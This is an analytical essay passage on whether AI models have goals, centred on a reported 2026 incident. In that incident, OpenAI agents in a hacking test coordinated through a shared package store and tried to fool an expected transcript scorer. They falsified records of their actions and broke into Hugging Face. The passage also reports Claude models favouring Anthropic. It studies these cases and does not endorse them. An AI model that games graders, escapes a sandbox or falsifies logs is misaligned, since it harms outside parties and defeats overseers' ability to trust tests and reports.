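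The experiment is good evidence that many models will do serious harm in some circumstances without being instructed to, but weak evidence that they had a lasting goal of their own. Running one story many times shows very precisely what a model does in that story, but not much about what it would do in another.

### Tests of a goal that carries over

If a model has a stable goal, it should pursue that goal in different settings and by different means. The table lists some results that would be evidence for or against such a goal.

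| Test | Evidence for a stable goal | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same outcome in another format, with a neutral option | The preference remains | It disappears or reverses |
| Attach the outcome to unrelated work | The work changes in ways that favour the outcome | The work stays the same |
| Block the usual way of reaching the outcome | The model finds another way | It repeats itself or stops |
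| Remove the hints from a story but leave the opportunity | The model still takes the harmful step | It stops doing so |
| Give the model a different name or character | It still pursues the outcome | Its aim changes with the character |
| Edit one pattern of internal activity | Behaviour changes in many settings | Only one behaviour changes, or none |

None of these studies applies all six tests to the same goal in one model. Betley and colleagues found one of the better candidates for a goal, a tendency of Claude models to favour Anthropic in several kinds of task. Claude models gave lower odds that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI. They also favoured Anthropic when advising users on a job offer. As a coding agent, Claude gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from an old Claude model than to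 those labelled as GPT-4o's, although one model had written them all. Asking it to grade fairly removed that bias, so if this is a goal, an instruction can easily override it.

This loyalty may also belong to the character rather than the underlying network. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to favour the name of whichever model they identify as. In one of its tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.98 out of 1 for preferring Gemini, but only 0.43 when the prompt gave it a false identity. Researchers could repeat the investment question after telling Claude that OpenAI had built it. If Claude then became more optimistic about OpenAI, its loyalty would be to whatever company the prompt named as its maker.

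## Did the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 have goals?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a hacking test in an environment meant to be sealed off. OpenAI describes what they did as unintended. Nobody had written a story for the agents, unlike in the blackmail experiment, where researchers wrote one and revised it to make bad behaviour more likely. Both sides of the argument about AI agency have since cited the break-in as evidence.

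### What the agents did

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve a secret string of characters, the "flag". ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because not every flaw lets an attacker in.

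OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant each to work alone. Some, mostly those with impossible tasks, looked for another way to pass. They found that they shared a store of software packages with other agents, and used it to leave messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent". The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

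Most of the agents in the test never used the message board. But of the 533 that were active on it when the attack took off, more than 90 per cent joined in.

The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. They could not run the main model, and how training had produced the behaviour was outside their remit. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also let them publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the others. They say some of their editing decisions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, though they stand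 by their conclusions. OpenAI's own report can't supply the missing wording because it contains almost no verbatim reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

### Fooling a check that nobody ran

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to find the right flag for any task without doing the task. Submitting the flag would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scoring program apparently checked nothing else. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already showed a flag it shouldn't have had. Much of their work over the following days went into trying to fool the transcript check they expected.

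The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
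| To see what was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned it | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and a model's stated reasons aren't always why it acts. But the agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the test. When other agents looked for a connection and found none, the coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in the attack.

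The agents' mistake is useful evidence because their behaviour fits what they had concluded about the scorer better than it fits the way OpenAI really scored the test. Someone who knew only the real scoring would have expected them to submit the flag within hours and stop, but they kept looking for ways to deceive the scorer. In the same way, we explain why a man is sprinting along an empty platform by the train he thinks is about to leave, even if the railway has cancelled it.

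The model's context contained text about a strict scorer, and its later output fitted that text, as a sceptic could point out. But the information affected many different actions, and agents passed it on to others that acted on it too. That is most of what we mean when we say that a dog believes its ball is under the sofa.

### Whose goal was it?

Fernández-Macías (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* that the agents had no goals of their own and were obeying rather than rebelling. The paper defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and it holds that the agents broke out only to serve an assigned goal more perfectly.

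It is strange to call this obedience. Under the instructions, each agent had to use only the specified flaw and would fail if it did anything else. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked very hard to get around it. OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking ability, and a stolen flag would have ruined the measurement. The agents were working towards a pass, but the instructions and OpenAI's purpose both required them to earn it.

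Fernández-Macías is right that the agents didn't invent this aim from nothing. Training had rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks, and Højmark and colleagues had already found that such training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about the grader. But if a goal must have no outside source, a trained sheepdog has no goals either.

The role-play explanation also fits only part of what happened. Agents that arrived late found a board full of messages about a "collective", and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This could be a model continuing the story it was given, as Archer and Suhendra would expect. But the agent that started the main board had no such messages to continue, and wrote the first one because it was stuck. The agents also had to find methods that worked on real servers, which takes more than writing a plausible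 story about a break-in.

### Helping the others

Some agents took risks that could only benefit other agents. They tried experiments that might wreck their own chance of passing, to tell the board something about the scorer. Some of the results would arrive after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to take part.

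People soon argued online about whether this was self-sacrifice. The answer depends partly on how much the agents thought they were giving up. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing. It could run an experiment that would end that chance but has a 10 per cent probability of raising the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the agent would lose 0.02 of a pass and the others would gain 0.1 × 300 × 0.01, or 0.3. The experiment is worth running if the agent values another agent's pass at more than one-fifteenth of its own. If its own chance were 50 per cent, it would have to value another agent's pass more than its own.

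So we should expect volunteers to have little to lose, and many of them did. Recruiting agents looked for others that had nearly used up their computing budgets, and told poisoned ones that they couldn't pass anyway. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter pressed it to keep its word, and it seems to have gone ahead. A third had come up with one of these kinds of experiment itself. Shortly before submitting its own work, it estimated that the version it had prepared would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of spoiling its result, so it cancelled it.

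These agents were weighing drawbacks against benefits, and they counted other agents' success as a benefit, though it is less clear why. According to Patel's *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents. An OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this training might explain the cooperation, but the question was outside the scope of their work. Some agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. One wrote, "We should obey collective." Obedience might explain why the agent that asked for a two-hour delay gave in, but it doesn't explain the request very well.

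### The argument over Patel's essay

The podcaster Patel retold the incident for a general audience as the rise and fall of three "civilizations", the second of which attacked Hugging Face. He compared the agent that started the main message board to Philip of Macedon, and the agent that took over its work to Alexander the Great. He described the agents as becoming "giddy with excitement", and many of them as dying.

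The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay dangerously misleading, in an argument that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reprinted and endorsed in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth objected to words such as "giddy" and "died", but also to "discovered", "assumed" and "wanted". He said agents are lines of code that do what the code specifies, "just as water finds its way down a slope". He thought Patel's language would distract people from OpenAI's lax sandboxing (isolation of the test environment), mislead them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights.

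The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) disagreed in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, arguing that treating AI systems as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as ordinary programs. He also denied that treating them this way excuses anyone. If OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, he argued, people could blame OpenAI without showing that the interns had no minds.

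A more limited position would still attribute beliefs and goals to the agents but drop the dramatic metaphors. One way to test these attributions is to ask whether the agents would have stopped if they had known how the grading worked.

People did not take sides according to where they worked. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports that two philosophers at Google DeepMind disagreed. Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to stop using words like "self-sacrificing" and "suicide", while Henry Shevlin warned that too little anthropomorphism also has dangers. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, thinks the AI industry is too ready to see intentions in what models do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped Patel with his research, told Axios (*Making sense of anthropomorphic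 AI*, 2026) that the agents aren't human but that it is extremely hard to describe the incident without anthropomorphic language.

### How far does the design explain it?

Seth and Marcus are right that OpenAI's actions explain much of what happened. The company trained the main model to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, and then gave many copies of it tasks that could not be done. OpenAI says that the agents rarely "gave up", and that some took bigger risks as they reasoned for longer (quoted in Reece 2026). The shared store of packages let them communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

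Training may have taught the agents some of these habits. Copies of the main model had been leaving each other messages in the same kind of store since May, while OpenAI was still training it. Patel infers that this helped them score higher, so training reinforced the habit. Willison (2026) also suspects the timing is key to explaining what went wrong. The economist Christian Catalini made a similar point against Patel, writing that the agents were "solving the problem we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on", meaning the kind of problem OpenAI had trained them to do well on.

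The company can use this explanation to decide what to change, without needing a theory of what the agents wanted. It can remove the impossible tasks, separate the agents' storage, and reward a model for reporting that it is stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes.

But the design explains only how the attack was possible, not why the agents did one thing rather than another. They went looking for information about a scorer because they had formed a false belief about it. Nobody at OpenAI had designed that belief or, as far as we know, expected it.

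The explanation from training also relies on the idea of a goal more than it appears to. Something can be persistent only if there is an outcome it keeps trying to reach. The phrases "gave up" in OpenAI's account and "solving the problem" in Catalini's also imply such an outcome.

Seth's comparison with water fails for a similar reason. Water follows the steepest path downhill at each point, and it doesn't climb a ridge to reach a lower valley on the other side. Agents on the board spent hours building shared tools that brought them no closer to a pass until much later. They also changed course because of what they read, which water can't do. Seth could reply that the agents' behaviour was still the result of a physical process running on a computer, but the same is true of a chess engine's moves, and we can still predict those by taking Dennett's intentional stance.

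### Does "human-like" predict better?

Goedecke lists four behaviors that are easy to explain if we think of the agents as human-like. Some agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, many worked on projects that brought them no immediate benefit, some planned while others carried out the plans, and a few argued or refused to cooperate. He says that someone who thinks of the agents as mere programs needs a new theory for each behavior. He also says that people who think of AI as human-like predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009.

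But people also do the opposite of most of these things. They let others do the work, keep useful discoveries to themselves, and report their colleagues. If the agents had done any of that, we could have called it human-like too, so the description doesn't predict much.

The comparison with humans sometimes fails where human behaviour is more predictable. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents free-riding on others' work. They found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. If 700 people joined a crime and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the probability that nobody would is about one in 1,100 (0.99⁷⁰⁰). This comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the agents could see no way to contact anyone, though they didn't look for one.

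The agents also worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they succeeded in small tests. Oddly, they showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it. One agent announced a risky proposal, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent.

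One reason for the differences is that nearly all of the 1,200 agents were copies of one network, with different tasks and different text in front of them. When 700 copies of a model make the same choice, the explanation may be a single tendency that training left in the weights, rather than the shared interest or persuasive leader we would look for among 700 people. This also makes their cooperation less surprising. Unlike Philip of Macedon and Alexander, who were different people, the founder of the board and its successor were working on the same task, and the handover was perhaps closer to someone leaving themselves notes for the next morning.

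Goedecke's better argument borrows Dennett's intentional stance. We can say that the chess program Stockfish is trying to protect its king without thinking that it is like a person in other ways. In the same limited sense, we can say that the agents were trying to get a pass, believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and gave some weight to helping other agents. This description accounts for most of what they did without leading us to expect that one of them would call the police.

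### If the agents had known how grading worked

The competing descriptions lead to different predictions about what the agents would have done if OpenAI had told them in the instructions that the scorer checked only the flag.

If the agents wanted to pass, they should have submitted the flag as soon as they had it. That would have ended their runs, and they probably wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face. If they wanted to solve the task honestly, the new line should have made no difference, because submitting a stolen flag still wouldn't have been an honest solution. And if training had simply given them a habit of breaking into things when stuck, they should have kept breaking in.

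The best evidence favours the first prediction, though it comes from only one case. Of all the agents described in the investigation, the one that cancelled its own experiment came closest to knowing the truth. It had concluded that its flag would probably be accepted, so it had little to gain from further tampering. It removed what it had set up and submitted minutes later.

Other evidence suggests that some agents would have continued. Two-thirds of those in the table sought infrastructure or passwords for general use, and 44 were at least partly exploring. Agents also built tools for each other's tasks, one of them partly for the "intellectual value", in the investigators' paraphrase. All of this could have been a means to passing, since an agent that doesn't know what will help may collect whatever it can. Or these behaviors could have become habits that would have continued after they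 stopped being useful. The transcripts don't show which, because many of the most active agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and probably never submitted anything.

OpenAI could run the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available. The investigators couldn't use the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Researchers could give GPT-5.6 Sol impossible tasks in a properly isolated environment, with and without the extra line, and count how often it tries to break out. This would apply Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts when its actions have different consequences.

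The extra line wouldn't show whether the agents cared about each other, since it would solve every agent's problem at once. To find out, researchers would have to give the information to a single agent and see whether it told the others before submitting. It probably would, since many of the agents in July shared discoveries freely, and some passed on their notes as their runs ended.

Whatever its result, the experiment would test only for goals within a single run. An agent that stopped after getting its pass might have had no aims beyond that task. The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can pursue outcomes nobody assigned, over several days and with considerable ingenuity, but much weaker evidence that the model carries a goal from one task to the next.

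### "Believed", "giddy" and "died"

Seth put "assume", "think", "want" and "figure out" on the same list as feeling emotions, but words that help us predict what an agent will do next should be kept separate from words that mainly imply it feels something or is alive.

| Word | What it predicts | What else it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "Believed" that the scorer read transcripts | The agent will try to change what the scorer sees, and will stop if it learns the truth | Nothing about feelings |
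| "Tried" to get a pass | If one way fails, it will look for another | Nothing about feelings |
| "Sacrificed" itself | It will give up its own chance if that helps the others enough | It had a life, or something like one, to lose |
| "Giddy" | Perhaps that it will drop its current work and turn to the message board | It felt pleasure |
| "Died" | It will send no more messages | It had been alive |
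| "Civilization" | Customs will spread from one agent to another | Many different individuals with a shared history |

The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "want" in the first way. He means outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims, not "subjectively felt urges" (quoted in Cheung, *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*). Gowers thinks the incident and others like it have shown beyond reasonable doubt that AI can have wants in that sense.

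There is little evidence for most of the emotional words. One agent did write "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board, but the model learned to write from people, who write things like that when they are excited. Patel also says that the founder of the board was "delighted by this underground brotherhood it had created". The reasoning he quotes for this is a paraphrase, and the investigators added the word "Excitement" in square brackets. They also say that the agent apparently thought the others had discovered messaging for themselves, and didn't fully understand that it had inspired them, so it can't have been delighted at what it had created. Patel's metaphor of a brotherhood with a proud founder led him to a claim about the agent's beliefs that the evidence contradicts.

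"Civilization" has some basis. The agents did develop customs, such as personal mailboxes and a rule that others could veto a plan, and the investigators could trace one agent copying the mailbox idea from another. "Network" or "group" would have conveyed this without suggesting 1,200 different minds. "Died" is harder to defend. When a run ends, the weights are unchanged and other copies keep working, so the word makes an ordinary event sound like a loss. Saying that the run ended explains the silence on the message board equally well.

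## Does the alignment problem rest on a mistaken picture of AI?

Federico Cugurullo thinks the mistake of seeing a will in machines has spread from popular writing into the alignment problem. In *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that people imagine an AI system with purposes of its own and then ask engineers and philosophers to tame it. In his view, the purposes that matter belong to the people who pay for the system.

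His main target is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May 2023, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Steve Omohundro, who invented the story of the murderous chess robot. The letter warned of a race to build "digital minds" that not even their makers can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said at the time that alignment was the most important problem humanity would ever have to solve.

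### Three alleged misconceptions

The first misconception, according to Cugurullo, is that AI acts of its own volition. He calls this animism and explains it as a shortcut, since it is much easier to credit ChatGPT with a personality than to study its algorithms. But he also quotes the computer scientist Sam Bowman, who says that any precise explanation of a language model's behaviour would be too complex for a human to understand. If Bowman is right, everyone needs a shortcut, including the engineers. Dennett's intentional stance is also a shortcut, with the advantage that we can check its predictions.

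The second misconception is that the development of AI is out of control. Cugurullo replies that some people do control it, though most of us don't. Countries such as China, the United States, Germany and France have national AI strategies, and the American government restricts exports of computer chips to China. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is building Neom, a group of new cities where algorithms and robots are meant to run all the services. Cugurullo argues that the prince is rushing the project to strengthen his position before his opponents can react. In Chinese smart cities, councils following national plans work with technology companies that must innovate to survive, and residents have little say. Fast development is therefore a choice, as it was when Henry Ford sped up his assembly line.

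The third misconception is that better algorithms and better ethics can solve the alignment problem. Philosophers usually divide alignment into a technical task, getting values into a system, and a normative one, deciding which values those should be. Cugurullo objects that neither task deals with who has power over AI. Citizens supply the data and poorly paid workers label it, but neither group helps decide what companies build. He wants the public to participate, and to be able to refuse a technology altogether as well as improve it. In Barcelona, residents' opinions increasingly influence an AI-driven platform for running the city, and in San Francisco in 2022, protesters stopped the police from deploying armed robots.

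The pause letter is an odd example of the second and third mistakes. It asks companies to stop, which would be pointless if nobody could stop them, and it mentions human cloning as a technology that society has held back. It also says that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", and calls for new regulators, independent audits and legal liability. Cugurullo's criticism about participation is stronger. The letter calls for AI companies and outside experts to write the safety rules, and for developers to work with policymakers, but it gives ordinary citizens no role.

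### What Winner and Marx thought about control

Cugurullo takes the idea of "autonomous technology" from Langdon Winner, who used the term in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) for the belief that technology has escaped human control and follows its own course. Cugurullo quotes a passage saying that there are always modernisers behind modernisation and industrialists behind industrialisation, and he presents this as Winner's own opinion.

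In the book, however, Winner is summarising a position he calls "voluntarist", which he then questions. He admits that it sounds like common sense, but he thinks there are points in technical change where no human will determines the result. He calls this technological drift. People develop many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and the technologies affect one another in ways that nobody planned, so everyone may control their own machine without anyone controlling the combined effect.

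Winner did not think drift excused anybody. He points out that city governments could have foreseen rising traffic noise and limited it before it damaged people's health. He also argues that industrial societies seldom try to limit an invention's effects in advance, partly because they count on getting more from it than its makers had in mind. "Technology always does more than we intend," he writes, and people know this so well that it has become part of their intentions. Similarly, a company that releases a general-purpose AI model hopes customers will find uses its staff never thought of, but some of the surprises will be unwelcome.

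In his essay on the bridges, Winner warned against assuming that finding the power holders behind a technology explains everything important about it. Cugurullo comes close to making that assumption when he advises readers to watch the puppeteers and not the puppet.

His other authority is Karl Marx. The paper cites Marx as an example of animism, for describing the factory as a monster with demonic power, but also as someone who saw through it. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx compared two descriptions of the factory by Andrew Ure, an admirer of the system. In one, workers tend a set of machines. In the other, the factory is a vast automaton and the workers are its organs. Marx thought the first could describe any large-scale use of machinery, while the second described its use by capital. Factory workers really did have to follow the machine's movements all day, so the second description doesn't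 exaggerate their working lives, even though the machine has no will and the arrangement suits its owner.

Marx had plenty of evidence that owners used machines deliberately. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, told an official commission that the self-acting tools he introduced after the engineers' strikes of 1851 had let him cut his workforce from 1,500 to 750 and raise his profits. Marx thought workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way their employers used machinery instead of the machinery itself, and Cugurullo wants critics of AI to learn the same lesson.

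But the owner isn't free in Marx's account either. Marx calls the capitalist one of the wheels in a social mechanism, and says that competition subjects each capitalist to "external coercive laws". An owner who stops investing will lose the business to a competitor who keeps investing.

The race between AI companies may work the same way. Suppose two companies would each gain 3 if both paused and 1 if both raced. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other loses 2. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paused than if both raced. The pause the letter asked for never happened. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian that many executives had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition, though they may have told him this just to be polite. If this is right, the outcome can be out of everyone's control even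 though each decision is deliberate.

The example also supports Cugurullo's view that the problem is political. If a government imposed a fine of 4 on any company that raced, racing alone would bring 1 instead of 5, and racing against a rival would bring −3 instead of 1. Pausing would then be a company's better choice whether or not its rival raced, a change that no improvement to an algorithm would have produced.

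### Deciding to build a system and controlling what it does

Even full control over whether and how fast companies build AI wouldn't guarantee control over what a trained system does. A drug company decides whether to develop a new pill, how much to spend and when to start selling it, but these decisions don't determine whether the pill damages the liver. The company has to find that out, and if it finds out too late, patients will be harmed despite its control over development.

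Cugurullo's examples are all about the first kind of control. The Saudi crown prince can speed up Neom or cancel it, but this doesn't tell him how a program managing its traffic will respond to a sandstorm. In July 2026, OpenAI chose the test, the computers and the number of agents, but it neither intended nor foresaw the attack on Hugging Face. Bowman's remark about explaining language models should have made Cugurullo more careful, because it is hard to steer something precisely when you can't tell why it does what it does.

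The power to refuse a technology is still valuable. Not building an AI system prevents any harm it would do, and San Francisco's protesters didn't need a theory of neural networks. But a veto also prevents any good the system might do, doesn't help people who want to use it safely, and has to come in time. Winner noticed that people often discover that a technology threatens their interests only after it has done so. He called the usual political response "barndoor closure", after the proverb about shutting the barn door once the horse has left. Citizens who want to object to an AI system before it does damage need somebody to find out what it will do, which is partly a technical job.

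### The argument without mental words

Cugurullo describes the fear behind alignment as a fear of superintelligent, conscious machines. But the researchers he criticises mostly don't rely on consciousness or volition. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention the dispute over whether machines really have goals and intentions, and say their view is compatible with either side. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. By this definition, which they admit is shallow, a robot can count as an agent while it is working and as a piece of metal when someone recycles it.

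They divide misalignment into three kinds of failure. The operators may be wrong about what they want, they may fail to convey it to the system, or the system may fail to turn it into the right actions. In one of their examples, Ted develops a program that screens job applications. He wants to avoid racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. But the program learns from past hiring decisions that were biased, and it uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. It reproduces the bias he wanted to remove, and we can explain why without assuming that the program dislikes anyone.

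Cugurullo himself says that AI systems already cause injustice and environmental damage, although they are indifferent to right and wrong. A system that can do harm without bad intentions can also be misaligned without them.

A simple calculation shows why the danger can grow with a system's power even if the system has no mind. Suppose a city uses a program to choose a bus timetable. The program scores each timetable by how long passengers have to wait, and nobody has told it that drivers need breaks. Every minute of break makes passengers wait a little longer. To keep things simple, assume that the timetables are otherwise equally good and that the breaks in them are spread evenly between 0 and 30 minutes. The program compares *n* timetables and picks the one with the shortest wait, which is also the one with the shortest break. On average, that break will last:

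30 / (*n* + 1) minutes

When the program has two timetables to choose from, the drivers get 10 minutes on average. With 29, they get one minute, and with 299, six seconds. This happens because the program gets better at raising a score that doesn't count the drivers' minutes, not because it becomes hostile to them.

Russell's warning, which Gabriel and Ghazavi quote, has this form. He worries that people will, perhaps inadvertently, give machines objectives that don't quite match their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable system needn't have humane goals. The table restates some familiar claims from this tradition and lists what each would require.

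| Usual wording | Without mental words | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The machine wants the wrong thing | Its search or training raises a measure that differs from what people intended | An imperfect measure |
| A superintelligence could have any goal | Skill at finding high-scoring actions does not fix what the score measures | A target that can vary separately from the skill |
| It will fight to stay switched on | If the score builds up over time, courses of action that keep the system running tend to score higher | A system that compares long courses of action and can affect whether it keeps running |
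| It will behave well until it is strong enough | It acts differently in tests and in use because it detects the difference | Internal states that track testing, and a target that reaches beyond the test |

The first claim is plainly true of many systems, including Ted's. The second is true of a chess engine, whose programmer can reverse the scoring function. It is more doubtful for neural networks, since Belrose and Pope may be right that training doesn't produce a separate slot for goals. The third doesn't apply to Ted's program, which only scores applicants and has no way of keeping itself running, but it could apply to a coding agent with access to the company's servers.

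A critic could object that "target" and "search" are really terms for mental activity. In the bus program they aren't, because the target is a line of code and the search is a comparison of numbers. The objection has some force for a trained network, since nobody can point to such a line. Experiments like those described earlier are needed to test whether a network does anything that deserves to be called searching for an outcome. So far, the evidence is much better for goals within a single task than for lasting goals, which the most alarming versions of the third and fourth claims seem to need.

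So the case made by Bostrom and Russell still holds without its mental vocabulary, although some parts of it need much more evidence than others. The picture of a rebellion does not hold. The pause letter asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and a reader could easily conclude that the danger depends on machines coming to life. Cugurullo rightly objects to that sentence, but he is wrong to think that the alignment problem goes away without it.

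### Whose values, and who decides?

The critics have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on what AI systems are. A company that says its model is "aligned with human values" hasn't told us which humans it means. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that alignment researchers often leave the word "values" undefined and hardly discuss whose values they mean. It also quotes the charge that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". For example, training a chatbot to be polite and discuss only banking makes it easier to sell.

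The pause letter describes AI as a matter for "humanity". Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, examined 31 texts about AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release, and found such language among both enthusiasts and people who fear catastrophe. They argue that it hides how unequally AI affects people. For instance, workers in poorer countries do much of the menial labour behind AI models, while most of the profits go to rich countries. People with a shared grievance also find it harder to organise if they keep hearing that everyone shares the same problem. The researchers picked the texts by hand, so their study can't show how common such language is. Some dangers would also affect nearly everyone. If an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic, "humanity" would be a fair word for the people at risk, although the poor would probably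 suffer more.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also quote a reply to the pause letter, in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others called for attention to the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies instead of imaginary minds. The two sides were closer than this sounds, since the first source the pause letter cites for the risks of AI is a paper Gebru helped to write.

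Some alignment researchers had asked whose values AI should follow before Cugurullo wrote his paper. Gabriel and Ghazavi ask which values people should build into AI, and who has the right to decide when people disagree about what is good. They observe that in most technical work, researchers imagine one person giving instructions to one machine. They call for "social value alignment", which would take account of many people's views, and recommend methods such as consulting citizens. They even suggest that developers should ask early on whether to build certain technologies at all. This is close to Cugurullo's remedy.

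Korinek and Balwit distinguish two problems that the slogan conflates. A system has *direct* alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and *social* alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. Ted's program lacks direct alignment because it doesn't do what Ted wants. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible, and keeps running it after learning that it has sharply increased political polarisation. The system does what Mark wants but harms other people, so it has direct alignment without social alignment.

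Economists would try to define social alignment with a social welfare function, a formula that combines the effects on everyone into a single ranking. Choosing the formula is a moral and political decision that engineering can't settle. Suppose a recommendation system has ten users. Version A makes nine of them better off by 2 points each and one worse off by 10, for a total of 8. Version B makes all ten better off by half a point, for a total of 5. If we go by the total, we should choose A, but if we care most about the person who does worst, we should choose B.

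Korinek and Balwit accept that a complete ranking is not achievable in practice and propose using a partial one. If version C makes every user better off by only a fifth of a point, B ranks above C under both formulas, whether or not the argument about A is settled. They expect social alignment to be achieved mostly through social norms, laws, markets and technical design. Cugurullo cites their paper with approval, so he knows that some writers on alignment share his concern.

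Recognising the question doesn't give the public any power to answer it, though. AI companies still write the guidelines that annotators follow. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, reports that research has focused on the technical problem of learning rewards. It also repeats a warning from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, one of the pause letter's signatories, that a sufficiently powerful system would give a small group of people enormous power. The review says that philosophical work on choosing values does little to address this.

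Better direct alignment could even make that danger worse. A dictator who replaced human police with perfectly obedient machines would no longer have to worry that some officers would refuse to shoot. Cugurullo's emphasis on the owners is most useful here. He worries about a small minority steering AI, and such a minority would have more power if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its operators want.

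*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. It traces misalignment to how people specify objectives, who has which information, and whose interests count. All three apply to Mark's network. He has chosen a crude objective, he knows about the polarisation while his users may not, and his interests count for more than theirs.

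*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that aligning AI with human values requires first aligning the economy with them. It is reasonable to expect companies that depend on growth to build systems that serve it, but work on AI doesn't have to wait for economic reform. A city can add drivers' breaks to its timetable program this week, and a country with a much fairer economy could still leave the breaks out by mistake.

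### What a vote can settle

The same limit applies to public participation. Suppose a citizens' assembly took over Ted's project and voted unanimously that the program must not discriminate by race. The assembly would have settled whose values should count, and far more legitimately than Ted could. But if its engineers then just deleted the column for race, they would get the same biased program. The assembly would still need people who can test the program, discover that it is using addresses, and change it.

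Cugurullo's criticism therefore hardly applies to direct alignment. That problem doesn't depend on whether the operator is a company, a prince or a democratic council, or on whether the system has a will. His criticism does apply to the claim that technical work of this kind is enough, and to any company that talks about human values when it means its own policies.

It also applies to some work on social alignment. Korinek and Balwit agree with Cugurullo that the problem is political, and mostly look to governance for solutions. Cugurullo would ask who does the governing. A regulator could force Mark to reduce polarisation without consulting a single user, and Mark's company might have helped to write the rules. In that case, the users' best hope might be to protest loudly enough to stop it, as the protesters did in San Francisco.

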